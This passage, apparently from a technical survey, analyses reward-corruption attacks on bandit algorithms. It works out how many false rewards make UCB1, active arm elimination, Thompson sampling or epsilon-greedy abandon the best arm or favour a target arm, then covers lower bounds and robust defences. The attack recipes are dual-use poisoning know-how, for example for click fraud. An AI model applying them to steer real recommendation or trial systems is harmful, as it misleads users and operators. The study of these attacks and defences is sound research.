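| B always pays 1 | 0.9 and 1 | about 7,900 | about 3,960 |
| Both | 0 and 1 | 80 | about 112 |

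Raising B is so slow because its falsified rewards can't go far above A's. The first 0.4 of the shift in either arm only cancels A's true lead. Lowering A by the maximum of 0.9 therefore leaves a false difference of 0.5, while raising B by its maximum of 0.5 leaves only 0.1. The number of plays needed is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so raising B takes 25 times as many.

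To create a false difference d, the adversary has to shift the averages by 0.4 + d in total and keep this up for 4L/d² plays of each arm. Its corruption level is therefore about

(0.4 + d) × 4L/d²

which falls as d grows. An adversary who tries to be discreet and lowers A only to 0.4, just below B, needs as much corruption as one who raises B to 1. The crudest lie costs the least. Falsifying both arms takes 160 false rewards, 80 for each, and AAE drops A after 160 rounds.

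These proportions depend on the example's high reward probabilities. Suppose instead that two ads have click rates of 2% and 1%. A bot that triggers the better ad and never clicks, like the one Lykouris and colleagues describe, can put the worse ad ahead by at most 0.01. With the same width, AAE would need about 792,000 plays of each ad before dropping the better one, and a million rounds are too few for that. A bot that always clicks on the worse ad puts it ahead by 0.98, so AAE drops the better ad after 83 plays of each. When honest clicks are rare, fake clicks are therefore much more dangerous to this version of AAE than missing ones.

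### Early and late attacks

The same false rewards do less damage later in the run, because honest observations already in the record dilute them. Suppose AAE has played each arm 100 times on honest rewards when the adversary starts to zero A. A has a total of 90 by then, and it keeps that total throughout the attack. After n plays of each arm, AAE drops A if

0.5 − 90/n > 2√(L/n)

This first holds at n = 626, so 100 honest plays of each arm raise the number of false rewards the adversary needs by two thirds, from 317 to about 526. If it falsifies the rewards of both arms, the number it needs rises from 80 per arm to 193.

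| Honest plays of each arm before the attack | False rewards of A needed | Round in which AAE drops A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 317 | 634 |
| 100 | 526 | 1,252 |
| 200 | 692 | 1,784 |
| 400 | 982 | 2,764 |
| 496 | no attack possible | never |

In the last row, AAE has already dropped B. The adversary has 992 rounds in which to begin, and the amount of corruption it needs roughly triples over that time. Lykouris and colleagues single out the early rounds for this reason when they compare their model with earlier ones. They expect an adversary to plant false rewards at the start to make the worse arm look better, and they regard this as the main obstacle that milder contamination models do not address.

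Even the late attacks in the table use few false rewards compared with the horizon. An adversary who arrives after 400 honest plays of each arm can still cause a regret of about 399,400 with fewer than a thousand false rewards.

### Why active arm elimination has no defence

Several properties of AAE contribute to the failure, and they do not all matter equally.

AAE is vulnerable partly because it decides on so few observations. Explore-then-commit also makes a single irrevocable choice, but in the example it first plays each arm about 24,000 times. To make it choose B, an adversary would have to zero about 10,700 of A's rewards, more than thirty times as many as for AAE. However, explore-then-commit has a regret of about 9,600 on uncorrupted rewards, compared with 198 for AAE. AAE keeps its regret low by stopping its tests early, which also allows a small amount of false evidence to mislead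 it.

The confidence widths don't protect against false rewards because they account only for random error. Random errors in uncorrupted rewards go in both directions and partly cancel, so the error of an average shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but false rewards can all shift the average the same way. After 317 plays, A's width is 0.25, while the adversary has shifted A's average by 0.9. Lowering the tolerated error probability δ from one in a hundred to one in a million only raises the number of false rewards the adversary needs from 317 to 465. δ limits only the chance that random error eliminates the best arm, though the user may well assume it covers corruption too.

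A better statistical test on the same data could not have caught the corruption either. An honest arm that never pays would also produce 317 zeros in a row, and dropping it would be right. AAE starts with no information that A pays nine times out of ten, so nothing in the first 634 rounds separates the two cases. Only plays of A after the adversary has stopped can distinguish them, which is why SAO and SAPO test arms repeatedly. The lower bound that Lykouris and colleagues prove for other algorithms, discussed in a later section, starts from the same difficulty.

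AAE's fixed schedule also helps the adversary, though less than one might expect. AAE plays the arms in turn, so even a weak adversary knows which arm is next and has to falsify A's rewards only when AAE plays it.

AAE would still drop A if it chose between the two active arms at random in each round. A weak adversary would then have to set A's reward to zero in all of the roughly 634 rounds, raising the corruption level from 285 to about 571. Random selection therefore doubles the corruption needed here, and with K arms it would multiply it by about K, but it does not change how the corruption needed grows with T. EXP3 recovers from the same 634 rounds because it keeps playing A and gives those rare plays more weight.

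AAE never restores an arm it has dropped, so a temporary error can cause regret for the rest of the run. Suppose the adversary stops after 316 false rewards, one short of the number it needs to eliminate A. AAE still has both arms. A's honest rewards then raise its average above B's after 711 plays of each arm, and AAE drops B after about 1,602. The regret is about 641, three times that of the clean run. One more false reward makes AAE drop A and raises the regret to about 399,900. AAE then plays B for the remaining 999,366 rounds, and although these are honest, B's rewards give no information about A. In a real run, the exact number of false rewards needed depends on chance, but there is always such a threshold.

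Permanent elimination can also work against the adversary. If the adversary waits until AAE has dropped B, falsifying every remaining reward will not change any of AAE's choices.

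## UCB: the best arm is neglected, not eliminated, 2018 to 2024

Lykouris and colleagues present AAE as another form of UCB and write that a small number of corruptions can trick such algorithms into eliminating the best arm. This is a simplification for UCB, because UCB1 never removes an arm and always returns to the best arm eventually. The damage comes from the wait, which grows exponentially with the number of false rewards. In the two-arm example, about 111 false rewards make the wait longer than the entire million-round run.

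### How long UCB1 stays away from the best arm

Suppose the adversary sets A's reward to 0 each of the first n times UCB1 plays it. A's average is then 0, and its index in round t is just its width, √(2 ln t / n). B's index is at least B's true mean, μ_B, as long as B's average is within its width of that mean. UCB1 therefore can't play A again until

√(2 ln t / n) ≥ μ_B, or t ≥ exp(n μ_B² / 2)

In the example, μ_B is 0.5, so UCB can return to A no earlier than round exp(n/8). Each additional false reward raises this bound by about 13%. The bound is the same however high A's own mean is.

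The formula omits B's width, which raises B's index and lengthens the wait. The third column of the table includes that width. All figures for the two-arm example are again arithmetic on average values.

| False rewards of A | Earliest possible return, exp(n/8) | Return when B's width is included | Regret if the adversary then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | round 148 | about round 1,420 | about 550 |
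| 60 | round 1,808 | about round 8,040 | about 3,200 |
| 80 | round 22,000 | about round 51,000 | about 20,400 |
| 100 | round 268,000 | about round 402,000 | about 161,000 |
| 109 | round 827,000 | after the horizon | about 400,000 |

After 111 false rewards, exp(n/8) exceeds a million. Including B's width lowers the number needed to 109. About 11 of these rewards would have been 0 anyway, so the corruption level is about 98. The number of false rewards needed grows with the logarithm of the horizon, as it does for AAE, and is about 166 for a billion rounds.

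An adversary who falsifies only A's rewards has to spread these lies out, because it can act only when UCB1 plays A. UCB1 plays A about 36 times in the first 1,000 rounds, 63 times in the first 10,000 and 87 times in the first 100,000. The 109th play comes at about round 973,000. The adversary therefore has to be ready for almost the entire run, though it acts less and less often.

UCB1 needed 109 false rewards and AAE needed 317 because of different constants, so the numbers don't show that UCB1 is three times as fragile. AAE drops A only when the false difference exceeds the sum of two equal widths, whereas UCB1 soon has so many plays of B that only A's width matters. If both used the same formula for the width, AAE would need four times as many false rewards as UCB1. UCB1's formula gives a somewhat larger width, which lowers the ratio to about three.

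The attack is weaker when honest rewards are rare, because μ_B is then small. With click rates of 2% and 1%, UCB1 would show the better ad about 114,000 times in a million rounds even if nobody clicked on it. A bot that never clicks therefore has to make a very large number of fake visits, although only about 2,300 of them would replace a real click.

### Recovery, and an attack that prevents it

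Once the adversary stops, a single honest reward is usually enough to start A's recovery. After 80 false rewards, for example, UCB1 returns to A at about round 51,000. An honest reward of 0.9, A's true mean, raises A's observed average from 0 to 0.011, while the extra play narrows its width by only 0.003. A's index therefore rises, and UCB1 plays A again in the next round. UCB1 keeps playing A in this way, and B's index stays below A's for the rest of the horizon.

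When A has n plays, an honest reward x changes its average by (x − average)/(n + 1), while its width falls by about half the width divided by n + 1. When A returns, its average is 0 and its width is about 0.5, so the average rises by roughly 0.9/(n + 1) and the width falls by roughly 0.26/(n + 1). Even without interference, A pays 0 one time in ten. If that happens on the first honest play, A is not played again for about 5,000 rounds.

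UCB1 therefore recovers from the attack that defeated AAE. Suppose the adversary sets A's reward to 0 in each of the first 634 rounds and then stops. UCB1 plays A only 31 times in that period because A looks bad, which limits the false evidence it collects about A. It returns to A at about round 640, and its total regret is about 240, compared with about 399,900 for AAE.

However, an adversary can get around this by first setting every reward to 0, which keeps the two averages equal and makes UCB1 alternate between the arms. After 222 rounds, each arm has 111 plays and an average of 0. The adversary then sets B's reward to 1 a few times, sets A's reward to 0 if UCB1 chooses A first, and stops corrupting rewards. B's uncorrupted rewards now raise its index in the same self-reinforcing way, while A's index can't reach 0.5 until after round 1,061,000. UCB1 plays B for almost the whole run and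 has a regret of about 400,000. The corruption level is only about 155, and all the corruption falls within about the first 230 rounds.

This attack supports the claim of Lykouris and colleagues that a little early corruption can cause linear regret in UCB, even though UCB never eliminates an arm. The same attack would barely affect EXP3, because a reward of 0 leaves its weights unchanged. After 222 rounds of zeros, it would still play each arm with probability 1/2.

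An adversary can still attack UCB1 later in a run, but has to falsify more rewards. By round 1,000 of an uncorrupted run, UCB1 has played A about 949 times, and those rewards stay in the average. An adversary who starts then has to falsify about 1,230 of A's rewards to keep UCB1 on B for most of the run. One who starts at round 100,000 has to falsify about 82,000. AAE, by contrast, can't be attacked once it has dropped B.

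### Attacks that promote a target arm

In 2018, Jun, Ma and colleagues studied how an attacker could make a learner play a particular inferior arm, the target arm. Their paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, was independent of the work by Lykouris and colleagues and was motivated by large commercial systems, where separate components choose the arm, record the reward and update the policy. An attacker with access to the data between these steps could steer readers towards certain news articles, or patients in a clinical trial towards one treatment.

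Their attacker is a strong adversary, which sees the chosen arm and can subtract any amount from the reward before the learner receives it. Seeing the arm is no advantage against a deterministic learner like UCB. Neither the attacker nor the learner knows the arms' means. The attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes, and the attack succeeds if the learner plays the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, all but a vanishing fraction of them. The important difference from the model of Lykouris and colleagues is that the changed reward may be any number, including one far below 0.

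The attack would be easy if the attacker knew the arms' means. Whenever the learner played an arm other than the target, the attacker could subtract slightly more than that arm's lead over the target from the reward. The learner would then face an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm. An algorithm with logarithmic regret would play the other arms only about log T times, and because the attacker would corrupt only those rewards, the total corruption would stay small.

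Jun and colleagues show that an attacker can do nearly as well without knowing the means. Their attack on UCB works like this:

1. Let the learner play each arm once without interference.
2. Whenever it plays the target arm, leave the reward alone.
3. Whenever it plays another arm, subtract the smallest amount that brings that arm's average down to the target's average, minus a margin for random error, minus a further amount Δ₀.

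The margin covers the error in the target's average, so the other arm stays at least Δ₀ behind even if the target's average later falls. Their version of UCB uses the width 3σ√(ln t / n), where σ measures the noise in the rewards. UCB can return to the other arm only while this width exceeds Δ₀, which means that the arm has had fewer than about 9σ² ln t / Δ₀² plays. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner therefore plays the target at least

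T − (K − 1)(2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ₀²)

times. If the attacker sets Δ₀ to about σ, the cost is of order log T multiplied by the sum of the other arms' leads over the target plus Kσ, up to smaller terms.

They also attack epsilon-greedy, which picks a random arm with a small probability ε_t and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average. Usually ε_t shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The attacker can't influence the random picks, but it can control the other rounds by keeping every other arm's average below the target arm's. The algorithm then plays each non-target arm only about log T times, and the total change the attacker makes to the rewards is again logarithmic in T.

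Jun and colleagues tested both attacks on two arms with normally distributed rewards. For epsilon-greedy, they set ε_t to 1/t and ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each. With a gap of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1, the learner played the target, which was the worse arm, in 9,994 of the first 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it. For UCB, they ran 100 trials of ten million rounds. UCB played the target in all but 2 rounds under attack, but only 156 times without it. Most of the total corruption came near the beginning, when the attacker pushed the better arm's average far down, and the total then grew slowly. The test problems were small and synthetic, but the results agree closely with the theory.

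### Why lowering the rival is cheaper than raising the target

An attacker could instead leave A alone and raise the rewards of B, the target. Jun and colleagues point out that this is inefficient, because a successful attack makes the learner play B almost all the time. The attacker has to raise the reward on every one of those plays, so the total corruption grows in proportion to T. An attacker who lowers the rewards of the other arms has to change them only when the learner plays those arms, which happens more and more rarely.

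In the two-arm example, setting all of B's rewards to 1 would raise its average above A's 0.9. UCB1 would then play A about 2,500 times and B about 997,500 times. About half of B's rewards would have been 1 anyway, so the attacker would have to change about 499,000 rewards, compared with about 98 when it sets A's rewards to 0. If the attacker stopped partway, uncorrupted rewards would gradually bring B's average back towards 0.5, and UCB1 would return to A.

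Raising B's rewards to 1 takes less than a hundredth as much corruption against AAE as against UCB1, because the adversary can stop once AAE has eliminated A. UCB1 keeps updating both arms' averages until the end.

As with AAE, the attacker needs less total corruption when it changes each reward by more, here because the learner then plays the arm less often. If the attacker lowers A's average only to 0.4, slightly below B's, UCB1 plays A about 2,500 times in a million rounds and the total change is about 1,250. Lowering the average to 0 requires a total change of about 98.

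### The cheapest attack when rewards can take any value

If a reward can be any number, the attacker can keep UCB1 away from A for the remaining rounds by changing only A's first reward. After a single play of A, UCB1's width for the arm at the end of the run is √(2 ln T), or about 5.26. To keep A's index below B's, the attacker has to change that first reward to about −4.75, which lowers it by about 5.65 on average.

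More generally, if A has n plays, the attacker has to lower its average by A's lead over B plus roughly the width, √(2 ln T / n). The width part takes a total change in rewards of n times the width, or √(2n ln T). This is smallest when n is 1, so the attacker needs the least total change if it corrupts a single reward by a large amount, and that amount grows only as √(log T).

Jun and colleagues noticed that their attack could reach this order if the attacker knew the horizon and chose Δ₀ accordingly. They left open whether an attacker who didn't know the horizon could do the same. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, showed that it could. Zuo's attack replaces the constant Δ₀ with 3σeⁿ, where n is the number of times the learner has played a given non-target arm. Each play nearly triples the gap between that arm and the target. UCB's width in round t is never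 more than 3σ√(ln t), so the learner can't return to the arm once eⁿ exceeds √(ln t), which happens after about ½ ln ln t plays. For a million rounds this is 1.3, which rounds up to two plays.

The attacker changes the rewards by a total of order Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the other arms' leads over the target, ignoring factors of log log T. The attacker doesn't need to know when the run will end.

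Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do substantially better. For two arms with normally distributed rewards, a gap Δ and a long enough horizon, an attacker who spends less than

Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1

fails with probability at least 0.9, in the sense that UCB still plays the better arm more than T/26 times. The proof looks at the last time UCB plays the target. At that moment the better arm's index must be lower than the target's, although the better arm has had far fewer plays and so has a much larger width. Only corruption can make up for that difference, and even if the better arm has had just one play, doing so costs about √(log T).

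### Rewards confined to a range

A system that records clicks as 0 or 1 would reject a reward of −4.75, so the attack in the two-arm example needs 109 false rewards instead of one. When rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can't push A's average below 0, so A's index is always at least √(2 ln t / n). UCB1 therefore keeps returning to A until n is about 2 ln T / μ_B², whatever the attacker does to A's rewards. This makes the number of false rewards of order log T rather than √(log T).

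Limiting rewards to a plausible range thus raises the total corruption the attack needs in the example from about 5.65 to about 98, which is still tiny compared with a million rounds. The limit also helps the learner indirectly, because the attacker must either keep enough access to the system to intervene repeatedly or falsify rewards from both arms at the start.

Jun and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed unbounded changes to rewards and that applications with bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis. Rangi and colleagues (2022) later confirmed that low-regret algorithms remain vulnerable when rewards are bounded.

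### Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy

The extended version of Zuo's paper, published in 2024 as *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, also covers Thompson sampling. This algorithm explores by drawing a random plausible value for each arm's mean and playing the arm with the highest draw. In the version Zuo analyses, each arm's draw comes from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average reward, with variance 1/n after n plays. The draws for an arm with few plays therefore vary widely, so it is sometimes played even if its average is low.

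The attack on Thompson sampling is almost the same as the one on UCB. The attacker pushes an arm's average down by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of plays, until the draws for that arm are almost never the highest. The total corruption needed is again of order √(log T), and Zuo proves a matching lower bound. If the total corruption is at most Δ + 0.1√(log T), Thompson sampling still plays the better arm more than T/10 times with probability at least 0.81.

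Zuo proves a higher-order lower bound on the corruption needed to attack epsilon-greedy. Suppose exploration picks each arm with probability c/t in round t. If the attacker's changes to the rewards total at most cΔ log T / 6, then with probability at least 0.8 the attack fails and the learner plays the better arm more than T/4 times, even if the attacker can change individual rewards by any amount. Exploration makes epsilon-greedy play the better arm at least about ½c log T times, however low that arm's recorded rewards are. Each of these plays yields an uncorrupted reward that is on average Δ higher than the target arm's, and the attacker has to cancel that difference every time. In UCB and Thompson sampling, an arm's recorded rewards determine how much the learner explores it, so one very bad reward can suppress nearly all future exploration of that arm.

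Randomness alone does not make an algorithm harder to attack. Thompson sampling is randomised, yet the total corruption needed to attack it grows no faster than for UCB. The 2020 version of the paper had suggested that UCB might be the easiest algorithm to exploit, compared with randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy.

An attack that needs corruption of a higher order of growth can still need less of it at realistic horizons. With ε_t = 1/t and two arms, exploration picks A only about seven times in a million rounds. An attacker who sees the chosen arm could keep epsilon-greedy on B with fewer than ten false rewards between 0 and 1, compared with 109 for UCB1. An attacker who had to commit before the draw would be much worse off, because it could not know in which rounds exploration would pick A.

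Zuo compared the attacks in simulations with two arms and a million rounds. These are the average costs when the gap is 1:

| Noise level σ | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

The learner played the better arm at most twice in each of Zuo's attacks. The total corruption needed to attack UCB rises faster with the noise level σ because UCB's confidence width is proportional to σ, whereas the spread of the draws in this version of Thompson sampling doesn't depend on it.

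### Attacking an algorithm without knowing which one it is

All these attacks assume the attacker knows the learner's algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) introduced an attack that works without this knowledge, called ACE (adaptive attack by constant estimation). The attacker keeps its own record of the true rewards. Whenever the learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker estimates that arm's lead over the target, adds a confidence width for each of the two arms, and subtracts the total from the reward. If the total is negative, the attacker leaves the reward unchanged.

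With high probability, ACE subtracts at least the arm's true lead over the target, so the target appears to be the best arm. Liu and Shroff prove that ACE succeeds against any algorithm whose regret is of order log T with high probability, and that the total change to the rewards is also of order log T. The attacker doesn't need to know how the algorithm explores, because the low-regret guarantee limits how often the algorithm plays arms that look inferior.

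ACE needs more corruption because it is general. In simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, it used slightly more than the specialised attack of Jun and colleagues against epsilon-greedy and much more against UCB. ACE subtracts only about as much as it needs to make an arm look inferior, so UCB keeps exploring that arm.

Liu and Shroff also studied attacks on stored data. Their example is a news site that collects clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night. An attacker who gets into the database before the update can see all the day's rewards and look for the smallest set of changes that will make the algorithm choose the target the next morning. For UCB, the changes only have to make the target's index the highest. This condition is linear in the rewards, so standard optimisation software can find the smallest set.

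The experiments used 1,000 randomly generated problems with five arms and 1,000 recorded rounds, and the target was always the arm with the lowest mean. Every attack succeeded. Measured as the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10% of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, less than 5% for Thompson sampling and less than 2% for UCB. UCB probably needed such small changes because it always plays the arm with the highest index, which keeps the indices close together, so a small change can reorder them. The attack controls only the choice made after that update, and the attacker may have to repeat the attack when new data arrive.

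### A defence that never stops exploring

The 2024 paper also proposes two defences. The first, the smoothed myopic response, plays the arm with the highest average but gives every other arm a small fixed probability ρ in each round. Unlike the exploration rate in standard epsilon-greedy, ρ does not shrink over time. The second, the quantal response, gives every arm a probability that rises exponentially with the ratio of its average to the highest average. This also keeps each probability above a fixed minimum.

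Constant exploration forces the attacker to keep corrupting rewards. In the two-arm example with ρ = 0.01, the learner would play A about 10,000 times in a million rounds even if A looked worse throughout. To hold A's average below 0.5, the attacker would have to reduce A's rewards by at least 0.4 per play, or about 4,000 in total. If it falsified only the first 109 of A's rewards, A's average would overtake B's after about 24,500 rounds. The total regret would be about 13,600, compared with 400,000 for UCB1 after the same number of false rewards.

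But the learner keeps playing B in 1% of the rounds after it has identified A. Even without corruption, this adds up to a regret of about 4,000, roughly sixty times UCB1's regret in the clean run, and it grows in proportion to T. Zuo therefore guarantees only that, with high probability and for a long enough horizon, the learner collects at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible true reward, minus a term that grows more slowly than T. This holds as long as the total corruption also grows more slowly than T. The user can make ε as small as desired by exploring less.

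Zuo's experiments show the same trade-off. The two arms gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. The attacker could change up to 1,000 rewards over 100,000 rounds, and it used these changes to turn the better arm's 1s into 0s. Learners that explored more found the better arm sooner but collected less reward afterwards.

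## The loss no algorithm can avoid, 2018 to 2019

UCB1 and AAE both have regret of order log T on honest rewards, and a corruption level of order log T can raise that to order T. These two algorithms may be badly designed for corrupted data, or any algorithm with such low regret may explore too little to detect corruption. Lykouris and colleagues proved in 2018 that low regret on honest rewards does make some added regret under corruption unavoidable, though far less than UCB1 and AAE can suffer.

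### Low regret leaves long stretches with little exploration

Their theorem applies to any algorithm, randomised or not, whose regret is at most of order log T / Δ on every uncorrupted problem with two arms. Between any two powers of T below T itself, such as T^0.5 and T^0.75, there is a number C for which some corruption of level at most C gives the algorithm a regret of order C with constant probability, meaning a probability that does not shrink as T grows. This holds even if the learner knows that the corruption level will be either zero or C. Regret here is measured on the corrupted rewards of a single run, not averaged over runs.

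The proof goes like this:

1. Start with an honest problem in which arm A pays 1 with probability ½ − Δ and arm B with probability ½. Each play of A costs Δ, so an algorithm with regret of order log T / Δ plays A on average at most about log T / Δ² times.
2. Divide the rounds between the two powers of T into stretches that each end at three times the round number at which they began. The number of stretches also grows like log T. In at least one of them, therefore, the algorithm plays A only a constant number of times on average. Call the round where this stretch begins C, so that it ends at 3C.
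3. Now suppose that A really pays 1 with probability ½ + Δ, which makes it the better arm. In the first C rounds the adversary falsifies A's rewards so that A appears to pay with probability ½ − Δ. Then it stops.
4. Up to round C the algorithm receives the same kind of rewards as in step 1, so it behaves the same way. Between rounds C and 3C it plays A only a few times. With constant probability those few honest rewards look no better than the false ones did, and the algorithm keeps playing B until round 3C.

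The two-arm example has the same structure, with average rewards of 0.5 + 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. Suppose the adversary makes A give a reward with probability 0.1 for the first 10,000 rounds, at a corruption level of about 8,000, and the learner plays B until round 30,000. Using average values again, and measuring on the corrupted rewards, the learner gains 0.4 a round over A during the attack, or 4,000 in total. It then loses 0.4 a round for 20,000 rounds, or 8,000. Its regret at round 30,000 is therefore 4,000, half the corruption level, and it cannot reduce this later because A is better in every remaining round. The stretch after the attack has to be twice as long as everything before it so that the loss outweighs the earlier gain.

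A "constant probability" can still be very small. A learner that explores at roughly the Lai-Robbins rate plays A about three times between rounds 10,000 and 30,000, and the chance that A returns 0 all three times is one in a thousand. UCB1 would play A about 20 times, and the probability of 20 uncorrupted zeros in a row is 10⁻²⁰. The theorem describes how regret grows with T and gives no useful estimate for a run of a million rounds.

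The adversary doesn't need luck against UCB1, because it can predict those 20 plays and falsify their rewards too. If the learner is randomised, a weak adversary would have to falsify A's reward in all 20,000 rounds, so the corruption would grow as fast as the damage.

### Why the theorem is about single runs

The argument comes from Auer and Chiang, who used it in 2016 to show what an algorithm must give up to do well on both stochastic and adversarial rewards. In their version, no rewards are corrupted, and a poor arm becomes good at some point and stays good. Lykouris and colleagues treated the arm's later rewards as genuine and its earlier ones as corrupted, so the amount of corruption the attack needs depends only on how long the early period lasts.

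Auer and Chiang also explain why such a result is hard to state for average regret. A learner that plays B for the first 10,000 rounds and switches to A as soon as the attack ends does better than either arm alone, with a regret of −4,000 on corrupted rewards. If most runs go like this, the average can be low or even negative although some runs go badly. They avoid this problem by using an adversary that reacts to the learner. Once the learner has played the improved arm more than a set number of times, the adversary makes it poor again, so the learner gains almost nothing by noticing the change. The expected regret against this adversary is also large.

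Exploring slightly more does not avoid the loss. A second theorem from Lykouris and colleagues covers algorithms whose regret on honest rewards is of order (log T)^(1+α) / Δ, for any α below 1. Such an algorithm can play A about (log T)^α times in the critical stretch. The chance that all of these plays give misleading rewards shrinks as T grows, but more slowly than any power of T, so the expected regret, counting runs with negative regret as zero, still comes close to order C.

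The argument fails at (log T)², because the probability of missing the change can then shrink as fast as an inverse power of T. Auer and Chiang found the same threshold in the adversarial setting, where SAO, the 2012 algorithm of Bubeck and Slivkins, attains it. SAO has regret of order (log T)² on uncorrupted rewards and, with high probability, keeps its regret near √T on arbitrary ones.

For average regret on corrupted rewards, the unavoidable loss is much smaller than C. Zimmert and Seldin proved that their algorithm Tsallis-INF has regret of order log T on honest rewards and, when C is large, √(C log T) on corrupted ones. They note that this does not contradict Auer and Chiang, whose lower bound is for a stricter kind of regret. Ito (2021) showed in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* that little improvement is possible, because some corruption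 of level C causes any algorithm to have average regret of order √(CK/Δ), up to a ceiling of √(KT).

### A bound for every algorithm

Lykouris and colleagues' theorem applies only to algorithms with low regret on uncorrupted rewards, which excludes EXP3. A simpler bound covers every algorithm when regret is measured on true rewards. Gupta and colleagues consider two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. A swap changes each reward by 1, so the corruption level is C on average.

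During these rounds, both arms give a reward of 1 with probability ½. The learner's observations are the same whichever arm is good, so it can't tell the two cases apart, however much computation it uses. Its expected plays of the bad arm in the two cases add up to 2C, so in at least one case it plays the bad arm at least C times in expectation. Each of those plays loses 1 in true reward, so in that case the learner's expected loss is at least C, even if it knows C in advance and however much it explores.

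Lykouris and colleagues had already noted a version of this in 2018. In their version, the adversary makes the two arms look identical for the first C rounds, and the learner loses C/2. Random swapping requires no corruption in about half the rounds, so the same amount of corruption lasts twice as long.

The numbers are similar in the two-arm example, where random swaps make both arms appear to give a reward with probability 0.7. The two rewards differ in half the rounds and the adversary swaps half of those, so the corruption level rises by 0.25 a round. A learner that plays B half the time loses 0.2 a round. An adversary with a corruption level of 100 can keep this up for about 400 rounds, over which the learner loses about 80.

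### How EXP3 keeps its guarantee

EXP3's regret bound for two arms and a million rounds is about 3,100, whatever the corruption level. But if the adversary swaps the rewards of 0 and 1 at random for the first 100,000 rounds, EXP3 loses 50,000, like any other algorithm that favours neither arm at the start. The bound doesn't limit this loss because it is measured on the corrupted rewards, while the loss is measured on the original ones.

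About half of the 100,000 rounds are honest and half falsified. EXP3 plays the bad arm in about half of each:

| First 100,000 rounds | Loss on true rewards | Loss on corrupted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 honest rounds | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 50,000 swapped rounds | 25,000 | −25,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 0 |

In a swapped round, the bad arm appears to give a reward of 1 and the good arm 0, so playing the bad arm counts as a gain. Gupta and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction by noting that, on corrupted rewards, these gains cancel the losses from the honest rounds. On true rewards, playing the bad arm is a loss in every round.

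The same split occurs when the adversary removes the gap instead of swapping rewards, which is close to the construction Ito uses. In the two-arm example, a corruption level of 8,000 can lower A's mean to just above 0.5 for 20,000 rounds. The learner can't reliably tell the arms apart in that time and plays B in about 10,000 of the rounds. Each of these mistakes adds almost nothing to the regret on corrupted rewards, which is only on the order of √(2 × 20,000), or 200. The regret on true rewards is about 4,000, because each mistake adds 0.4.

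### The right count for click fraud and fake reviews

For click fraud and fake reviews, regret should be measured with true rewards. Ito's general rule applies because the corruption changes only what the learner observes, not what it gets. Suppose an ad platform runs EXP3 under the swapping attack. The 25,000 in apparent gains that offset its regret are bot clicks, which bring the advertiser no customers. A √T regret bound on corrupted rewards is of little use here because it counts those clicks the same as real ones.

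Gupta and colleagues suggest a third way to count regret, which includes only the rounds that were not falsified. This arguably fits click fraud best, since a bot's search has no customer to lose. It doesn't help the learner much, because the loss in the table above is then 25,000, half the loss on true rewards but still proportional to C.

### A loss proportional to C is not a loss proportional to T

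The swapping attack makes some loss unavoidable, but that loss accounts for only a tiny part of AAE's regret. The second column of the next table gives the loss that random swapping forces on an algorithm that does not know which arm is better. EXP3's figures are its bound of 3,100 plus 2C for the conversion to true rewards, and they assume a weak adversary. The last column gives the regret from the earlier section's attack on both arms, which needs a corruption level of only about 112.

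| Corruption level | Forced on any algorithm by swapping | EXP3, at most | AAE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | about 90 | about 3,300 | about 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 5,100 | about 400,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 23,100 | about 400,000 |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 203,100 | about 400,000 |

At a corruption level of 112, AAE loses more than four thousand times what swapping would force it to lose. EXP3's guarantee shows that this excess is avoidable. An algorithm can also have low regret on honest rewards without being as fragile as AAE. The one that Gupta and colleagues present in the same paper has regret of order KC plus terms that grow only as a power of log T.

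The unavoidable loss grows in proportion to T only if the corruption does too. In the two-arm example, an adversary needs a corruption level of about 250,000 to swap rewards at random for all million rounds. Any algorithm with no prior reason to favour A then loses about 200,000.

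## Algorithms that withstand corruption, 2018 to 2026

Some researchers have repaired AAE by removing the causes of its failure one at a time. Others started from adversarial algorithms and made them learn faster when rewards are uncorrupted. The guarantees in this section hold against a weak adversary, which sets the rewards before the learner draws its arm. The figures for the two-arm example are again calculated from average values.

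### Wider confidence intervals

AAE's confidence width covers only random error. Lykouris and colleagues add a term for corruption, so that the width after n plays becomes

√(L/n) + C/n

An adversary with corruption level C can change an arm's total reward by at most C, and so its average over n pulls by at most C/n. On the clean event, the wider interval therefore contains the arm's true mean whatever the adversary does. A's interval then never lies entirely below B's, so AAE never drops A.

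The wider intervals also take longer to separate. AAE now drops B only when 2√(L/n) + 2C/n falls below the gap of 0.4. The table shows the effect of this delay when no rewards are corrupted.

| C used in the width | Plays of each arm before AAE drops B | Regret on honest rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 496 | about 198 |
| 100 | 1,304 | about 520 |
| 300 | 2,645 | about 1,060 |
| 1,000 | 6,841 | about 2,740 |
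| 10,000 | 55,230 | about 22,100 |
| 100,000 | more than the run allows | about 200,000 |

When C is large, the test takes about 2C/Δ plays of each arm. Each play of B adds Δ to the regret, so the allowance adds about 2C in total. Lykouris and colleagues state their bound as order (log T + C)/Δ for each inferior arm, but later remark that C can replace the C/Δ term.

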